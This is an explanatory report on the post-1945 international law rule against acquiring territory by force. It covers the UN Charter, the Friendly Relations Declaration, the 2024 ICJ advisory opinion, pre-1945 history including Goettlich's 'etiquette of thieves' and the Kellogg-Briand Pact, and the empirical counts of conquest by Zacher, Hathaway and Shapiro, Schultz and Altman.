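# The post-1945 rule against territorial conquest as a precedent for pluralist orders

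## What does the rule against conquest forbid?

The rule against conquest prohibits states, under international law, from acquiring another state's territory by the threat or use of force. For centuries, a state that won a war could lawfully keep the land it had taken. The present rule dates from 1945, when fifty governments in San Francisco signed the United Nations Charter, the treaty that founded the UN, and it now binds practically every state. These states have no common ruler. They differ over religion, markets, democracy and the purposes of government, and many keep armies mainly because of one another, yet they have all accepted this limit on expansion. Political scientists argue over whether the limit changed anything, and philosophers want to know what rivals without a shared idea of the good life can agree on.

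### The Charter's text and its two exceptions

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter requires members to "refrain in their international relations from the threat or use of force against the ...".

The rule covers only "international relations", so a government that fights rebels inside its own borders does not break it. The word "threat" matters because a state can take land without a battle. In March 1939 Hitler threatened to bomb Prague and so made the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, sign his country over to German protection. Under the Charter that threat would be unlawful even if no attack followed, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty obtained this way. The San Francisco conference rejected Brazil's proposal to add economic measures, which supports the usual reading of "force" as armed force. The phrase "political independence" extends the rule to an invader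 who leaves the border where it is but installs an obedient government.

The Charter does not define "territorial integrity". According to *Territorial integrity*, a legal commentary attached to the UN Watercourses Convention, a treaty on shared rivers, lawyers now take the phrase to express a general aim of keeping boundaries stable. In *Territorial integrity and the war on terror*, the geographer Elden (2005) separated two meanings that usually go together. In the first, which is the one the rule against conquest protects, borders stay where they are, and outsiders may neither seize land nor sponsor a breakaway region. In the second, a state is sovereign inside its borders and outsiders keep out of its affairs. Days before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, George W. Bush, Tony Blair and José María Aznar promised a unified Iraq with its territorial integrity respected, a promise the Australian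 senator John Cherry mocked as inconsistent with invading the country. The invaders left Iraq's borders in place but violated its sovereignty within them.

The closing phrase of Article 2(4) makes the ban on force wider than a ban on conquest. In 1946 British warships swept mines from Albanian waters without Albania's permission. Britain later argued before the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, that the operation had not deprived Albania of territory or independence. The court rejected this defence in 1949 and found that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty. Most lawyers read Article 2(4) in the same broad way, so that a state can seriously breach it without taking any territory.

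There are two exceptions. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs". "Collective" means other states may come to the victim's aid. States using this right must report their actions to the Security Council, the UN's fifteen-member body for peace and security. The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

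The other exception is the Council's own authority under Chapter VII. The Council must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may order measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade or diplomatic relations (Article 41), and if it considers these inadequate it may take military action (Article 42). Such decisions need nine votes, and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may vote against. A party to a dispute must abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto enforcement against itself. The law professor MJ Durkee made this point about the United States in a January 2026 WashU interview, *Why international law forbids forcible seizure of territory*, when President Trump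 was contemplating a takeover of Greenland.

Neither exception lets the user of force keep land. A state that fights in lawful self-defence may push the attacker back and hold enemy territory while the danger lasts, but it does not gain title to that territory. After the 1991 Gulf War, as Elden recounts, the victors considered dismembering Iraq and rejected the idea, and Iraq lost no territory to Kuwait as a punishment. *What Weight to Conquest?*, a 1970 article by Stephen Schwebel, later president of the International Court of Justice, argues instead that a state which takes land in lawful self-defence has a better title to it than a previous holder who had seized it unlawfully. This argument has not prevailed in the UN's organs or at the court, but it highlights the rule's greatest difficulty, which is that it protects aggressors' borders as well as victims' and so reduces what a state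 loses if it starts a war and is defeated.

### Conquest and its neighbours

A conquest attempt is one state's seizure of territory from another by military force, without consent and with the aim of keeping it. It need not succeed. Argentina's landing on the Falkland Islands, a British territory that it claimed, in April 1982 was a conquest attempt even though Britain had retaken the islands by June.

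Annexation is a state's formal claim that territory has become its own. Iraq, for example, invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and declared it part of Iraq within a week. Occupation is military control of foreign territory without such a claim or a lawful transfer of sovereignty. The United States and Britain occupied Iraq in 2003 and 2004, but neither wanted to make it part of its own territory. An occupation may be lawful or unlawful, depending on how it began and what the occupier does.

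In a secession, part of a state breaks away to form a new one, as South Sudan did in 2011 after a referendum that the Sudanese government had agreed to hold. Such a secession is not conquest, but one backed by a neighbour's soldiers or weapons may be conquest in disguise. The rule also permits agreed transfers of territory. In 2015, India and Bangladesh exchanged 162 enclaves, small areas of each country surrounded by the other, under a treaty that both had ratified. The rule allows borders to change, but it requires consent given without a threat of force.

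The rule protects existing borders, however they came about. New states in South America and Africa mostly kept the lines that colonial powers had drawn, under the doctrine of *uti possidetis*. Elden quotes the Organisation of African Unity's 1964 Cairo declaration that the borders at independence are "a tangible reality". In 1986 a chamber of the International Court of Justice, deciding a frontier case between Burkina Faso and Mali, treated the doctrine as a principle of general international law. Since most of the world's borders go back to some earlier seizure, the rule in effect ratifies old conquests while forbidding new ones.

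### How later texts spelled the rule out

Article 2(4) does not mention conquest or annexation by name. The UN General Assembly made the prohibition explicit in its *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970). Under the Declaration, a state's territory "shall not be the object of military occupation" resulting from force that contravenes the Charter, no other state may acquire it by the threat or use of force, and states shall not recognise any such acquisition as legal. Only the clause on occupation is limited to force that contravenes the Charter. On a natural reading, a lawful war can therefore produce a lawful occupation, but no war can produce title. The Declaration does not affect valid agreements older than the Charter or the powers of the Security Council. The exception for older agreements protects the settlement of the Second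 World War, in which Germany lost a good deal of land.

The declaration also gives states a duty not to use force "as a means of solving international disputes, including territorial disputes", so a government may not send in the army even if it sincerely believes a province is its own. Argentina claimed the Falkland Islands as its own when it invaded them in 1982, and most would-be conquerors can make a similar claim.

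The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974), adopted without a vote, begins its list of aggressive acts with invasion, any resulting military occupation "however temporary", and any annexation by force of another state's territory or part of it. Under the definition, no political, economic or military consideration may justify aggression, and no territorial gain from it is lawful. The Assembly meant the text to guide the Security Council in deciding whether aggression has occurred, but the Council has rarely if ever used it for that purpose, according to the United Nations' introductory note on the resolution, also titled *Definition of Aggression*. The International Court of Justice has made more use of it, and has held that its provision on sending armed bands into another country reflects customary law.

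These documents get their legal weight from customary law. Under the Charter the General Assembly can only recommend, so its declarations are not binding by themselves. But a practice becomes binding on all states, including those that never signed a treaty, when states generally follow it in the belief that the law requires it. Lawyers treat a declaration that no government opposed as good evidence of that belief.

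States can agree by treaty to set aside most rules of international law between themselves, but not a peremptory norm, also called *jus cogens*. According to Orakhelashvili's summary of the 1969 Vienna Convention in *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC*, an agreement that derogates from a peremptory norm has no validity. A treaty like the secret protocol of August 1939, in which Germany and the Soviet Union agreed to divide Poland, would today be void from the start.

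Durkee, in WashU's interview, says outright that the rule against conquest is peremptory. In 2022 the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that codifies the law, adopted twenty-three conclusions on peremptory norms, with an annex of examples that it described as non-exhaustive. The annex lists the prohibition of aggression but does not list the acquisition of territory separately. Since the 1974 definition of aggression includes annexation by force, little further argument is needed to treat the rule against conquest as peremptory too. The General Assembly's legal committee was cautious about the Commission's text as a whole. A 2023 UN draft resolution took note of the conclusions and of the range of comments that governments had made on them, which is how diplomats acknowledge a text without endorsing it.

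### The 2024 advisory opinion

The International Court of Justice gave the fullest recent judicial statement of the rule in its *Advisory Opinion of 19 July 2024*. The General Assembly had asked the court about the legal consequences of Israel's policies in the Palestinian territory it has occupied since 1967, which includes the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Gaza Strip.

The court held that territory is occupied when a foreign army has actual authority over it. The army need not be present everywhere if it can enforce that authority within a reasonable time. The occupier must administer the territory for the benefit of the people who live there. Its control is assumed to be a temporary response to military necessity and "cannot transfer title of sovereignty". From this the court derived its test for annexation, which it defined as the forcible acquisition of occupied territory through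 its integration into the occupier's own. Annexation requires an intent to control the land permanently. A state may show that intent by declaring sovereignty (annexation *de jure*), which is what the word usually means, or, without any declaration, by creating facts that are hard to reverse (annexation *de facto*).

It then applied the test and concluded that Israel's policies amounted to annexation of large parts of the territory, and so breached the prohibition on acquiring territory by force. It pointed to the growth of settlements, the wall and the roads that connect them to Israel, the use of natural resources, the proclamation of Jerusalem as Israel's capital, and the extension of Israeli law, fully in East Jerusalem and extensively in the West Bank.

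Two of the court's replies to counter-arguments apply well beyond this case. Some participants had invoked Israel's historical ties to the land. The court answered that it did not need to rule on such claims and that, in any event, force is not a way to resolve them. It replied to the argument from security that a state's security concerns cannot override the prohibition. It added that each state owes this obligation to all others (*erga omnes*), which is why third states have duties too, including non-recognition, the refusal to treat a forcible change of territory as lawful.

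By eleven votes to four, the judges found Israel's continued presence in the territory unlawful. Three of those four, Judges Tomka, Abraham and Aurescu, joined the majority of fourteen to one in holding that Israel must stop new settlement and evacuate the settlers. They disagreed with the majority about whether unlawful annexation makes the whole occupation unlawful. Only Vice-President Sebutinde voted against on both points. Advisory opinions are not binding, as ThePrint noted in its report on the ruling, and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, rejected this one, saying that the Jewish people "are not occupiers in their own land". He denied that the rule applies without disputing the rule itself, which is the usual form of such denials.

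### What "Westphalian" means

People often call this arrangement of sovereign states "Westphalian", after the Peace of Westphalia, the treaties signed at Münster and Osnabrück in October 1648 that ended the Thirty Years' War in central Europe. The word now describes a world of territorial states that are supreme at home, legally equal, and do not interfere in one another's internal affairs.

The treaties were mostly about the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of German lands under an elected emperor. They fixed 1624 as the baseline year for settling which confession could hold which churches and worship where. They confirmed that the Empire's princes could make alliances with foreign powers, provided that these were not aimed at the emperor or the Empire. They contain no general principle of sovereign equality or non-intervention, and they made France and Sweden guarantors of the settlement,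 which gave both a standing reason to interfere in German affairs. They also contain no rule against conquest, and they gave the victors territory. Sweden received western Pomerania and the bishoprics of Bremen and Verden, and France received Habsburg rights in Alsace.

The link between 1648 and modern sovereignty owes much to later writers. Leo Gross, an international lawyer, set it out in a classic 1948 article for the three-hundredth anniversary of the Peace of Westphalia. Andreas Osiander attacked it in *Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* (2001), arguing that nineteenth- and twentieth-century authors had read their own idea of the sovereign state back into treaties about something else. Others defend the date as a convenient marker for a change that took much longer. Both sides can accept that Europe had a system of independent states for some three centuries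 before those states agreed not to take one another's land, so the rule against conquest does not follow from sovereignty alone.

### Legal rule, social norm and pluralist order

Lawyers and political scientists mean different things by "norm". A legal norm is a rule that a recognised source, such as a treaty or custom, has made law. It stays valid when someone breaks it, as a speed limit does on a road where everybody speeds. In social science, a norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group ought to behave, such as the expectation that people queue. It exists only to the extent that people hold the expectation, and the evidence for it is whether they comply when doing so is against their interests, what excuses they give when they don't, and how others react. Political scientists use "territorial integrity norm" in this second sense, to mean the expectation that states should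 not change borders by force.

It is easy to show that the law forbids conquest, but this does not show that states share a commitment against it. The Definition of Aggression, for example, is a legal text written to guide the Security Council, which has ignored it. The law and the commitment also influence each other, because custom rests partly on what states do and believe. If enough states openly disregarded a rule for long enough, it would eventually cease to be customary law.

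That second matter bears on what kind of order the states form. A pluralist order is one in which parties with different and rival ways of life coexist under limited common rules, with no shared goal. International society comes close to this. The UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration gives every state an "inalienable right to choose its political, economic, social and cultural systems", and the states that joined in it included communist dictatorships, absolute monarchies and liberal democracies. But the UN Charter also commits its members to human rights and to economic and social progress, which a strict pluralist would have left out. Governments differ widely over what these goals require, though, and have found it much easier to agree that none of them may conquer another.

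That agreement may be a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each party keeps only while the balance of power makes it worth keeping. Or the parties may hold to it for its own sake, in which case an order whose members profess no common view of the good contains at least one substantive commitment, a commitment against expansion. While no state is strong enough to profit from breaking the truce, the two readings predict much the same behaviour, and it is hard to tell which is right. They would predict different behaviour if power shifted sharply, as it might if advanced AI made a few states far stronger than all the others. The rest of this report therefore examines whether a pluralist order already contains a commitment against expansion, and whether that commitment could survive a large shift in power.

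## Was conquest lawful before 1945?

Rival powers restrained conquest among themselves well before 1945, but they denied the same protection to nearly everybody else. The usual history instead has the rule against conquest begin abruptly in the first half of the twentieth century. If that were right, the commitment against expansion would be a recent invention, and rival states would have managed without one for centuries.

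### Title by victory

Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, law professors at Yale, give the standard account in *The Internationalists* (2017). They call the law that European states followed from the seventeenth century until 1928 the "Old World Order". No court could make a government pay a debt or keep a treaty, so the law let states enforce such claims by war. Hathaway and Shapiro derive four rules from this permission. The victor gained title to captured land. Nobody could prosecute a ruler for waging war. A treaty signed under the threat of force was binding. Neutral states had to treat both sides alike, so they could not, for instance, embargo only the aggressor.

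Scholars trace title by victory, the legal ownership of land won in war, to Hugo Grotius, the Dutch jurist who published his treatise on war in 1625. Krever recounts in *Into the Bramble Patch* that Grotius in principle permitted conquest only to prevent or redress a wrong. But each side would claim to be the wronged one, and with no judge above them nobody could be sure who owned the land, so he let victory decide. Kerry Goettlich adds in *Could conquest return?* that Grotius also held that states should honour even an unjust peace treaty, since many wars could not otherwise end. Under such rules, Mexico ceded California and much of today's American Southwest in 1848, while American troops occupied its capital, and other governments treated the land as American from then on.

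Sharon Korman, who wrote the standard history of the right of conquest, defined it as a right to authority over land that a state has already conquered, whether or not the invasion was lawful, rather than a right to attack. Property law has a rough parallel in the squatter who comes to own a house by holding it long enough, although he never had a right to break in. Goettlich (2025) builds on this distinction in *Territorial Integrity As an Etiquette of Thieves*, citing the English jurist Robert Phillimore, who wrote in 1854 that great jurists everywhere had condemned the partitions of Poland, though the powers responsible still held the land.

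Lawyers disagreed about whether a right of conquest existed. McMahon's 1940 survey of jurists, which Goettlich also uses, found English and American writers in favour, continental Europeans evenly split and South Americans almost all against. Governments usually behaved as if they needed a justification for conquest. Bismarck annexed Alsace-Lorraine in 1871 only after manoeuvring France into attacking first, so that contemporaries blamed France for the war.

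A firmer principle applied between states at peace. In 1842 Britain and the United States settled a quarrel over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces had burned in American waters, and agreed that civilised states must respect the inviolable territory of independent nations. But a declaration of war suspended this principle, and the law put few limits on declaring war. A government that took a province in an unjust war might therefore own it, even if many lawyers thought the government had done wrong.

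### Restraint among the empires

Goettlich's main claim is that between 1815 and 1914 no European state conquered territory from another's formally established colonies, although the standard story treats these states as the least restrained of all. The political scientist Kalevi Holsti counted eighteen wars within Europe in that period and none between European empires overseas. In the preceding century, 14 per cent of the wars he counted between Europeans had been about colonial competition. Goettlich calls this restraint an "etiquette of thieves" because the same governments were meanwhile conquering most of Africa and much of Asia.

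He has no colonial conquests to examine, so he looks at crises in which one nearly happened. For each, he asks whether the two powers appealed to a right of conquest or to existing agreements, whether they used shared technical methods to draw the boundary, and whether they treated crossing a boundary as a cause for war.

In 1885 Russia's advance through Central Asia reached the edge of Afghanistan, whose foreign relations Britain controlled and which Britain had promised to defend. Russian troops attacked and defeated an Afghan force near Panjdeh, and the British prime minister, William Gladstone, came close to declaring war. Russia claimed that the attack had not violated Afghan territory, rather than claiming Panjdeh by right of conquest. Its position was arguable, because an 1873 agreement had defined Afghan territory only vaguely. Goettlich thinks that local officers probably acted without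 orders. A joint boundary commission, which had started work the year before, continued through the crisis, and one of the worst deadlocks ended when the two sides agreed that both would conduct surveys. Russia kept Panjdeh and in return gave up other land that nobody had previously disputed. The chief British commissioner argued that once the line was marked, peace would no longer depend on ambitious frontier officers, because Russia would cross it only if it was ready for war.

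Russia ended up with Panjdeh, which its soldiers had attacked. So the case is good evidence that two empires preferred a surveyed line to an open claim of conquest, but weaker evidence that force gained nothing. It also falls outside Goettlich's claim, strictly read, because Afghanistan was never formally a British colony.

The other crisis came in 1898 at Fashoda, on the upper Nile in Sudan. A small French expedition under Jean-Baptiste Marchand arrived about two months before Herbert Kitchener, whose Anglo-Egyptian army had just defeated the Mahdists, the Islamic movement that ruled Sudan. Britain claimed the region by right of conquest from the Mahdists, but the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, also had Egypt state that it had never abandoned its own older claim. France relied on Marchand's occupation, and also argued that his mission was part of a larger one that had set out before 1895,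 when Britain warned that any French expedition to the Nile valley would be "an unfriendly act". Although no agreed boundary existed, both governments tried hard to prove that they had not trespassed.

Marchand's party was far too small to fight, and he expected Britain to respond by calling a European conference. Kitchener was polite to him, but in London Salisbury refused to negotiate until the French left, and the *Evening News* compared them to a man found in someone else's back garden. France withdrew the expedition. This looks very much like the weaker side giving way to the stronger, and Goettlich grants that France backed down because it was unprepared for war. He relies instead on how the two powers argued. Britain openly invoked conquest against the Mahdists, but neither power invoked it against the other.

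He has to explain why the restraint held overseas but often failed in Europe. After defeating Napoleon, the great powers formed the Concert of Europe, whose members claimed joint responsibility for order and held a presumption against unilateral changes to borders. Nationalism kept undermining this presumption in Europe. A government that wanted a province could say that the people there belonged to its own nation, and Italy held plebiscites in the territories it annexed. Europeans did not think of their colonial subjects as nations, so they had no comparable excuse for taking another empire's colony. They also believed that they shared a mission to civilise the rest of the world, and free trade allowed them to profit from places they did not rule.

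Fear also played a part, since tiny settler populations knew that a war among Europeans might set off a revolt. When war came in 1914, the *East African Standard*, a settler newspaper in British Kenya, called for Africa to stay neutral, and Belgium, under invasion at home, ordered its colonial forces not to attack the neighbouring German colonies. London opposed neutrality, and the fighting spread to Africa.

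Perhaps, though, the empires left one another's colonies alone simply because their home governments were at peace. Goettlich accepts that no two European states with active colonial rivalries fought each other in this period, and that the restraint would probably not have been complete if they had. But Goettlich replies that colonial powers did fight three wars in Europe, including the Crimean War, and that in the eighteenth century quarrels over colonies had regularly spilled over into European wars. This partly answers the objection, but with so few serious crises to study, luck could still account for a good part of the restraint.

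Recognition as a "civilised" power protected a state's territory better than strength did. Other empires respected the colonies of Belgium, a small country that could hardly have defended them. The Ottoman Empire was much larger, and in 1856 the great powers had formally committed themselves to its territorial integrity, but Europeans went on taking its provinces as late as 1911, when Italy conquered Tripolitania, in today's Libya. Goettlich argues that they did so because they did not regard a largely Muslim empire as civilised. His claim also covers only European conquerors, and in 1898 the United States took the Philippines, Puerto Rico and Guam from Spain.

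The etiquette is both an encouraging and an uncomfortable precedent for pluralist orders. Tsarist Russia, republican France and parliamentary Britain distrusted one another and disagreed about how to govern, yet for a century none of them took the others' colonies. They did share one substantive idea, a belief in their own civilisation, which also marked out the peoples they felt free to conquer. Their agreement not to expand against one another made it safer for them to conquer those peoples.

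### From the Covenant to Nuremberg

After the First World War, governments began to write down a promise that did not depend on belonging to the European group of states. Under Article 10 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, signed in 1919, members undertook to respect and preserve one another's "territorial integrity and existing political independence" against external aggression. Disagreement over what this meant began at once. American senators feared that the article would drag their country into foreign wars, and it was the main reason the United States never joined the League. Canada tried several times to remove or change the article, and asked why Canadian soldiers should defend borders that might be unjust. In 1923 France occupied the Ruhr, a German industrial region, Italy occupied the Greek island of Corfu, and the League failed to agree on a definition of aggression.

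President Woodrow Wilson, who had championed Article 10, read it narrowly. He told the Senate that only taking a country's land destroys its territorial integrity, and that armed intervention does not. This reading allowed the United States to keep sending troops to Latin America while opposing conquest in principle. The Covenant still permitted war after a state had followed certain procedures, and lawyers disputed whether the winner of a lawful war could annex territory.

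In August 1928 fifteen governments signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact in Paris. They condemned "recourse to war for the solution of international controversies" and renounced war "as an instrument of national policy". According to Cochran's *The Hidden Success of the 1928 Peace Pact* (2018), 63 states had ratified it by 1934, more than had ratified any earlier treaty. The pact has no enforcement provisions and does not mention territory or conquest. Hathaway and Shapiro nevertheless see it as the end of the old order, because the old rules depended on war being legal. Once war was illegal, they argue, conquest could not give title to land, and neutrals no longer had to treat the aggressor and the victim alike.

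Japan soon tested this when its army began to seize Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in September 1931, later setting up a puppet state there. In January 1932 the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, notified Japan and China that the United States would not recognise any arrangement brought about in violation of the Pact or of American treaty rights. In *Could conquest return?*, Goettlich traces the idea of non-recognition to American commercial policy. Since 1899 the United States had pressed for an "Open Door" in China, meaning equal trading rights for all foreign powers and no partition of the country. An earlier secretary of state, William Jennings Bryan, had sent a very similar note in 1915, which the other powers largely ignored.

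By 1932 the United States was much stronger, and Japanese attacks had spread to Shanghai, where the European powers had people and property. Britain's foreign secretary, John Simon, wanted to satisfy Washington without imposing sanctions on Tokyo, so he had a paragraph on non-recognition added to a mild League Council statement of 16 February. Smaller European and Latin American states then pressed the League's Assembly to adopt the doctrine because they worried about their own borders. But Japan kept Manchuria until 1945, and Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936.

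In 1946 the international tribunal at Nuremberg convicted Nazi leaders of crimes against peace, reasoning that a war in breach of the 1928 Pact was illegal and that those who planned it were criminals. The political scientist John Mueller is unimpressed. In *Roundtable XXI-15* (Jackson, Gorman and colleagues, 2019), an exchange between the book's critics and its authors, he points out that Stalin, Hitler's accomplice in 1939, was not tried, and he thinks the victors would have held the trials even without the Pact.

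Other critics dispute the choice of 1928 as the turning point. Hathaway and Shapiro support it with a chart that treats 1816 to 1928 as a single period and shows conquest declining afterwards. The historian Nicholas Mulder, in Humanity's *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, objects that such a long first period hides a decline that was already under way. Colonial conquest had been falling since the 1890s, and he finds that conquest virtually ceased in March 1921, when the war between Poland and Soviet Russia ended. Of the 21 transfers and exchanges of territory between then and April 1928, only two involved force: the United States' annexation of Kingman Reef, a shoal in the Pacific, and Lithuania's seizure of the Klaipėda region on the Baltic. A reviewer in Reviews in History called Hathaway and Shapiro's statistics "an elaborate numerical charade".

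Mulder's evidence counts against 1928 as the turning point, although seven quiet years after an exhausting war do not prove much by themselves, and a new wave of conquest followed in the 1930s. In the exchange that Jackson and colleagues published, the historian Stephen Wertheim argues that the law changed more between 1914 and 1919 than in the five years on either side of the Pact. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that the rapid change in law and state practice in the 1930s and 1940s is hard to explain without the Pact, and they cite Stimson's use of it. Both views fit a gradual change in which the League came first and the Pact supplied the legal argument.

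Hathaway and Shapiro concede, as Mulder notes, that the Pact appealed to Western powers because it protected what they had already conquered. The Japanese government was outraged when League members that still ruled large empires condemned Japan over Manchuria. The new rule covered far more states than the old etiquette had, but its starting date favored states that had finished expanding.

### Inherited borders in Latin America and Africa

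Weaker states wanted a rule against conquest long before the great powers wrote one. As Spain's American colonies became independent from 1810 on, their governments adopted *uti possidetis*, the doctrine of inherited borders, which left no unclaimed land for a European power to occupy and gave the republics a common test for disputes with one another. In 1826 delegates at a congress in Panama drafted a treaty in which the new states would guarantee one another's territory, but hardly any ratified it. At the first conference of American states, held in Washington in 1889 and 1890, Latin American delegates backed a declaration that conquest was inadmissible in American public law. The United States resisted, and a compromise text never came into force. Latin American diplomats had also proposed a duty not to recognize conquests decades before Stimson, and in 1933 they secured one in the Montevideo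 Convention.

Their own governments did not always comply. In the War of the Pacific, which began in 1879, Chile took Bolivia's entire coastline and a province of Peru. Colonial officials had also left many boundaries vague. In the 1930s Bolivia and Paraguay fought a three-year war over the Chaco, a thinly populated lowland that each claimed based on colonial documents.

African governments faced a similar problem in the 1960s, because Europeans had often drawn their borders through existing peoples and kingdoms. Morocco and Algeria fought over their border in 1963, and Somalia claimed the Somali-inhabited parts of Ethiopia and Kenya. These disputes led to the Organisation of African Unity's Cairo declaration of July 1964. Few of the leaders who adopted it liked the colonial borders, but most had a neighbour with a plausible claim on some of their territory. Morocco and Somalia, which had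 the most to gain from changing the borders, refused to accept the declaration.

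## Has conquest become rarer?

The two African governments that rejected the Cairo declaration, Morocco and Somalia, both later sent troops over a border. In 1975 Morocco moved into Western Sahara, a colony that Spain was preparing to leave, and it still holds most of the land. In 1977 Somalia invaded the Ogaden, a Somali-inhabited region of Ethiopia, but lost it within eight months. A researcher could count these as two conquests, one or none. Somalia kept nothing, and Morocco took its land from a departing empire that had agreed to hand over the administration, so no independent state permanently lost territory.

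All the estimates in this debate depend on choices like these. Researchers nevertheless agree that since 1945 hardly any government has tried to absorb a whole state, but governments have continued to seize small pieces of territory. They disagree about how much these smaller seizures have declined. If states have given up only the largest conquests, their commitment against expansion is much narrower than the one in the UN Charter.

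### How often wars moved borders

Mark Zacher's *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), an early and much-cited study, examined wars over territory since the seventeenth century. Nearly 80 per cent of those before 1945 ended with a redistribution of land, compared with about 30 per cent of those after. Zacher linked the decline to the spread of the territorial integrity norm among both Western and developing countries.

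Zacher's percentages measure how territorial wars ended. They would fall if attackers kept trying but lost more often, and would stay high if such wars became rare but attackers still won them. They also leave out seizures that the victim did not go to war over. The figures therefore suggest that states that fought for land after 1945 got it less often, but they do not show whether fewer states tried.

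### How much land changed hands

Hathaway and Shapiro's case for the 1928 Pact rests partly on a count of conquests. With the help of eighteen Yale law students, they analysed cases in which a state acquired land during a military conflict, using data from the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic record of wars between states since 1816. The current edition of the project's *Territorial Change (v6)* list covers peaceful and violent changes of territory from 1816 to 2018 that involved at least one recognised state, and identifies which side gained and which lost. Hathaway and Shapiro summarised their results in *Outlawing war, it actually worked*, a newspaper article that Gulf News reprinted.

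| | 1816–1928 | Since the Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of conquest | about one every ten months | about one every four years |
| Average area taken per year | 114,088 square miles | 5,772 square miles |
| Average state's yearly risk of being a victim | 1.33% | 0.17% |

The area conquered fell to about a twentieth of its earlier level, and the number of conquests fell to between a quarter and a fifth, so the average conquest also became smaller.

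But the victims changed too. Mulder's essay in Humanity gives the number of recognised states in these data as 23 in 1816 and some 45 by 1914. With that many states, a yearly risk of 1.33 per cent implies one victim every two or three years, yet there was a conquest every ten months. More than half of the conquests must therefore have fallen on peoples the dataset does not count as states, most of them in Africa and Asia. After 1945, a risk of 0.17 per cent across roughly 150 states implies one victim every four years, which accounts for all the conquests in the table. By this rough estimate, the yearly number of conquests suffered by recognised states fell by only about half. The risk to each state fell to about an eighth of its earlier level because there were many more states.

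The growing number of states may make conquest look rarer in recent figures, since many of the new states are islands or have no quarrel with anyone. *Holding the World Together?* (2025), by the Stanford political scientist Kenneth Schultz, deals with this problem better than earlier counts. Schultz counts only forcible territorial changes between independent states from 1816 to 2025, which excludes colonial wars, and he includes occupations and transfers made under threat as well as open conquests. He then adjusts for the number of pairs of states that share a border, since these are the most likely to fight over land. The adjustment makes the decline after the Second World War clearer. This is the best evidence that the fall in successful conquest is more than a by-product of decolonisation.

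Schultz also notes that conquests before 1945 tended to come in clusters, many of them around the two world wars. An average such as one every ten months therefore fits few actual decades. This clustering also makes the rarity of conquest since 1945 less surprising than it would be if conquests came at a steady rate, because no third world war has set off another cluster.

In October 2022 The Economist measured conquest by population rather than area. It estimated that perhaps 1 per cent of the world's population came under new rulers through conquest in a typical decade between 1850 and 1940. In the forty years before the article, excluding Ukraine, it put the total at fewer than 100,000 people, almost all of them in districts that Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over in 2020. That total must exclude Kuwait, which had about two million inhabitants when Iraq annexed it, presumably because Iraq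 held it for only seven months.

Hathaway and Shapiro treat the years 1929 to 1948 separately. Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union took a great deal of land in that period, but nearly all of it, apart from what Stalin kept, soon returned to its earlier holders. Hathaway and Shapiro find it startling that these reversals reached back to 1928, the year of the Pact, and not just to the outbreak of war in 1939. The match with the Pact's date is weaker than it looks because, on Mulder's count, conquest had almost stopped in the seven years before the Pact, so the Allies would have had hardly anything to reverse from that time. They also reversed much older Japanese conquests, taking away Taiwan, which Japan had taken from China in 1895, and Korea, which it had annexed in 1910. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal, who studies how states die, also prefers 1945 as the turning point, according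 to a 2017 blog post by Pezeshk, then a doctoral student at the University of Massachusetts.

### Counting attempts

Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, counted all attempts at conquest, including failed ones, because a list of successes cannot show whether governments stopped trying. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) reports 151 attempts between 1918 and 2018. Of those since 1945, four aimed at whole states and 65 at parts of states.

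Three post-war attempts to absorb a whole state are hard to dispute. North Korea invaded South Korea in 1950 and failed. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975 and merged with it the next year. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990 and lost it to an American-led coalition in 1991. A sceptic could still call the Korean and Vietnamese wars civil wars, because each side claimed to be the government of the whole country. Other candidates depend on what one means by a state. Indonesia invaded East Timor in December 1975, nine days after a local party declared independence from Portugal. In the same year India absorbed Sikkim, a Himalayan kingdom already under its protection, after Indian troops disarmed the palace guard and voters approved the merger. Even with both included, the list is very short for three-quarters of a century. Between 1935 and 1940 alone, Ethiopia, Austria, Czechoslovakia, Albania,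 Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were all absorbed by larger neighbours or distant empires.

By contrast, about half of attempts to conquer parts of states succeeded, and Altman found roughly the same proportion before and after 1945. If attackers' chances of success had collapsed, as Zacher's percentages imply, this proportion should have fallen.

Altman's data include 82 attempts at conquest from 1918 to 1945, or about three a year. The 69 attempts since then average just under one a year, even though the number of states has roughly tripled. The earlier period includes the Second World War and the fighting that followed the First, which raises its average. The decline within the post-war period is much smaller. The 35 attempts since 1975 average about 0.8 a year, not far below the average for the whole post-war period.

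The way states take land has changed more. Before 1945, according to Altman, a state attempting conquest often started a war and then tried to occupy a large territory. Since then, states have more often used a fait accompli, a quick, limited seizure that they hope the victim will accept without fighting. They have increasingly picked places with few inhabitants and no defending garrison. In the winter and spring of 1999, for example, Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain posts near Kargil, in Indian-held Kashmir, including some that Indian troops had left for the winter. Pakistan had gambled that India would not fight to retake them. India did, and it recovered nearly all of the heights by July.

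According to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018), Altman had earlier counted 112 seizures by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, while only thirteen publicly declared threats induced a state to hand over land in those years. A state that wants a small piece of territory usually just takes it, though lawyers often picture conquest as an ultimatum or an invasion.

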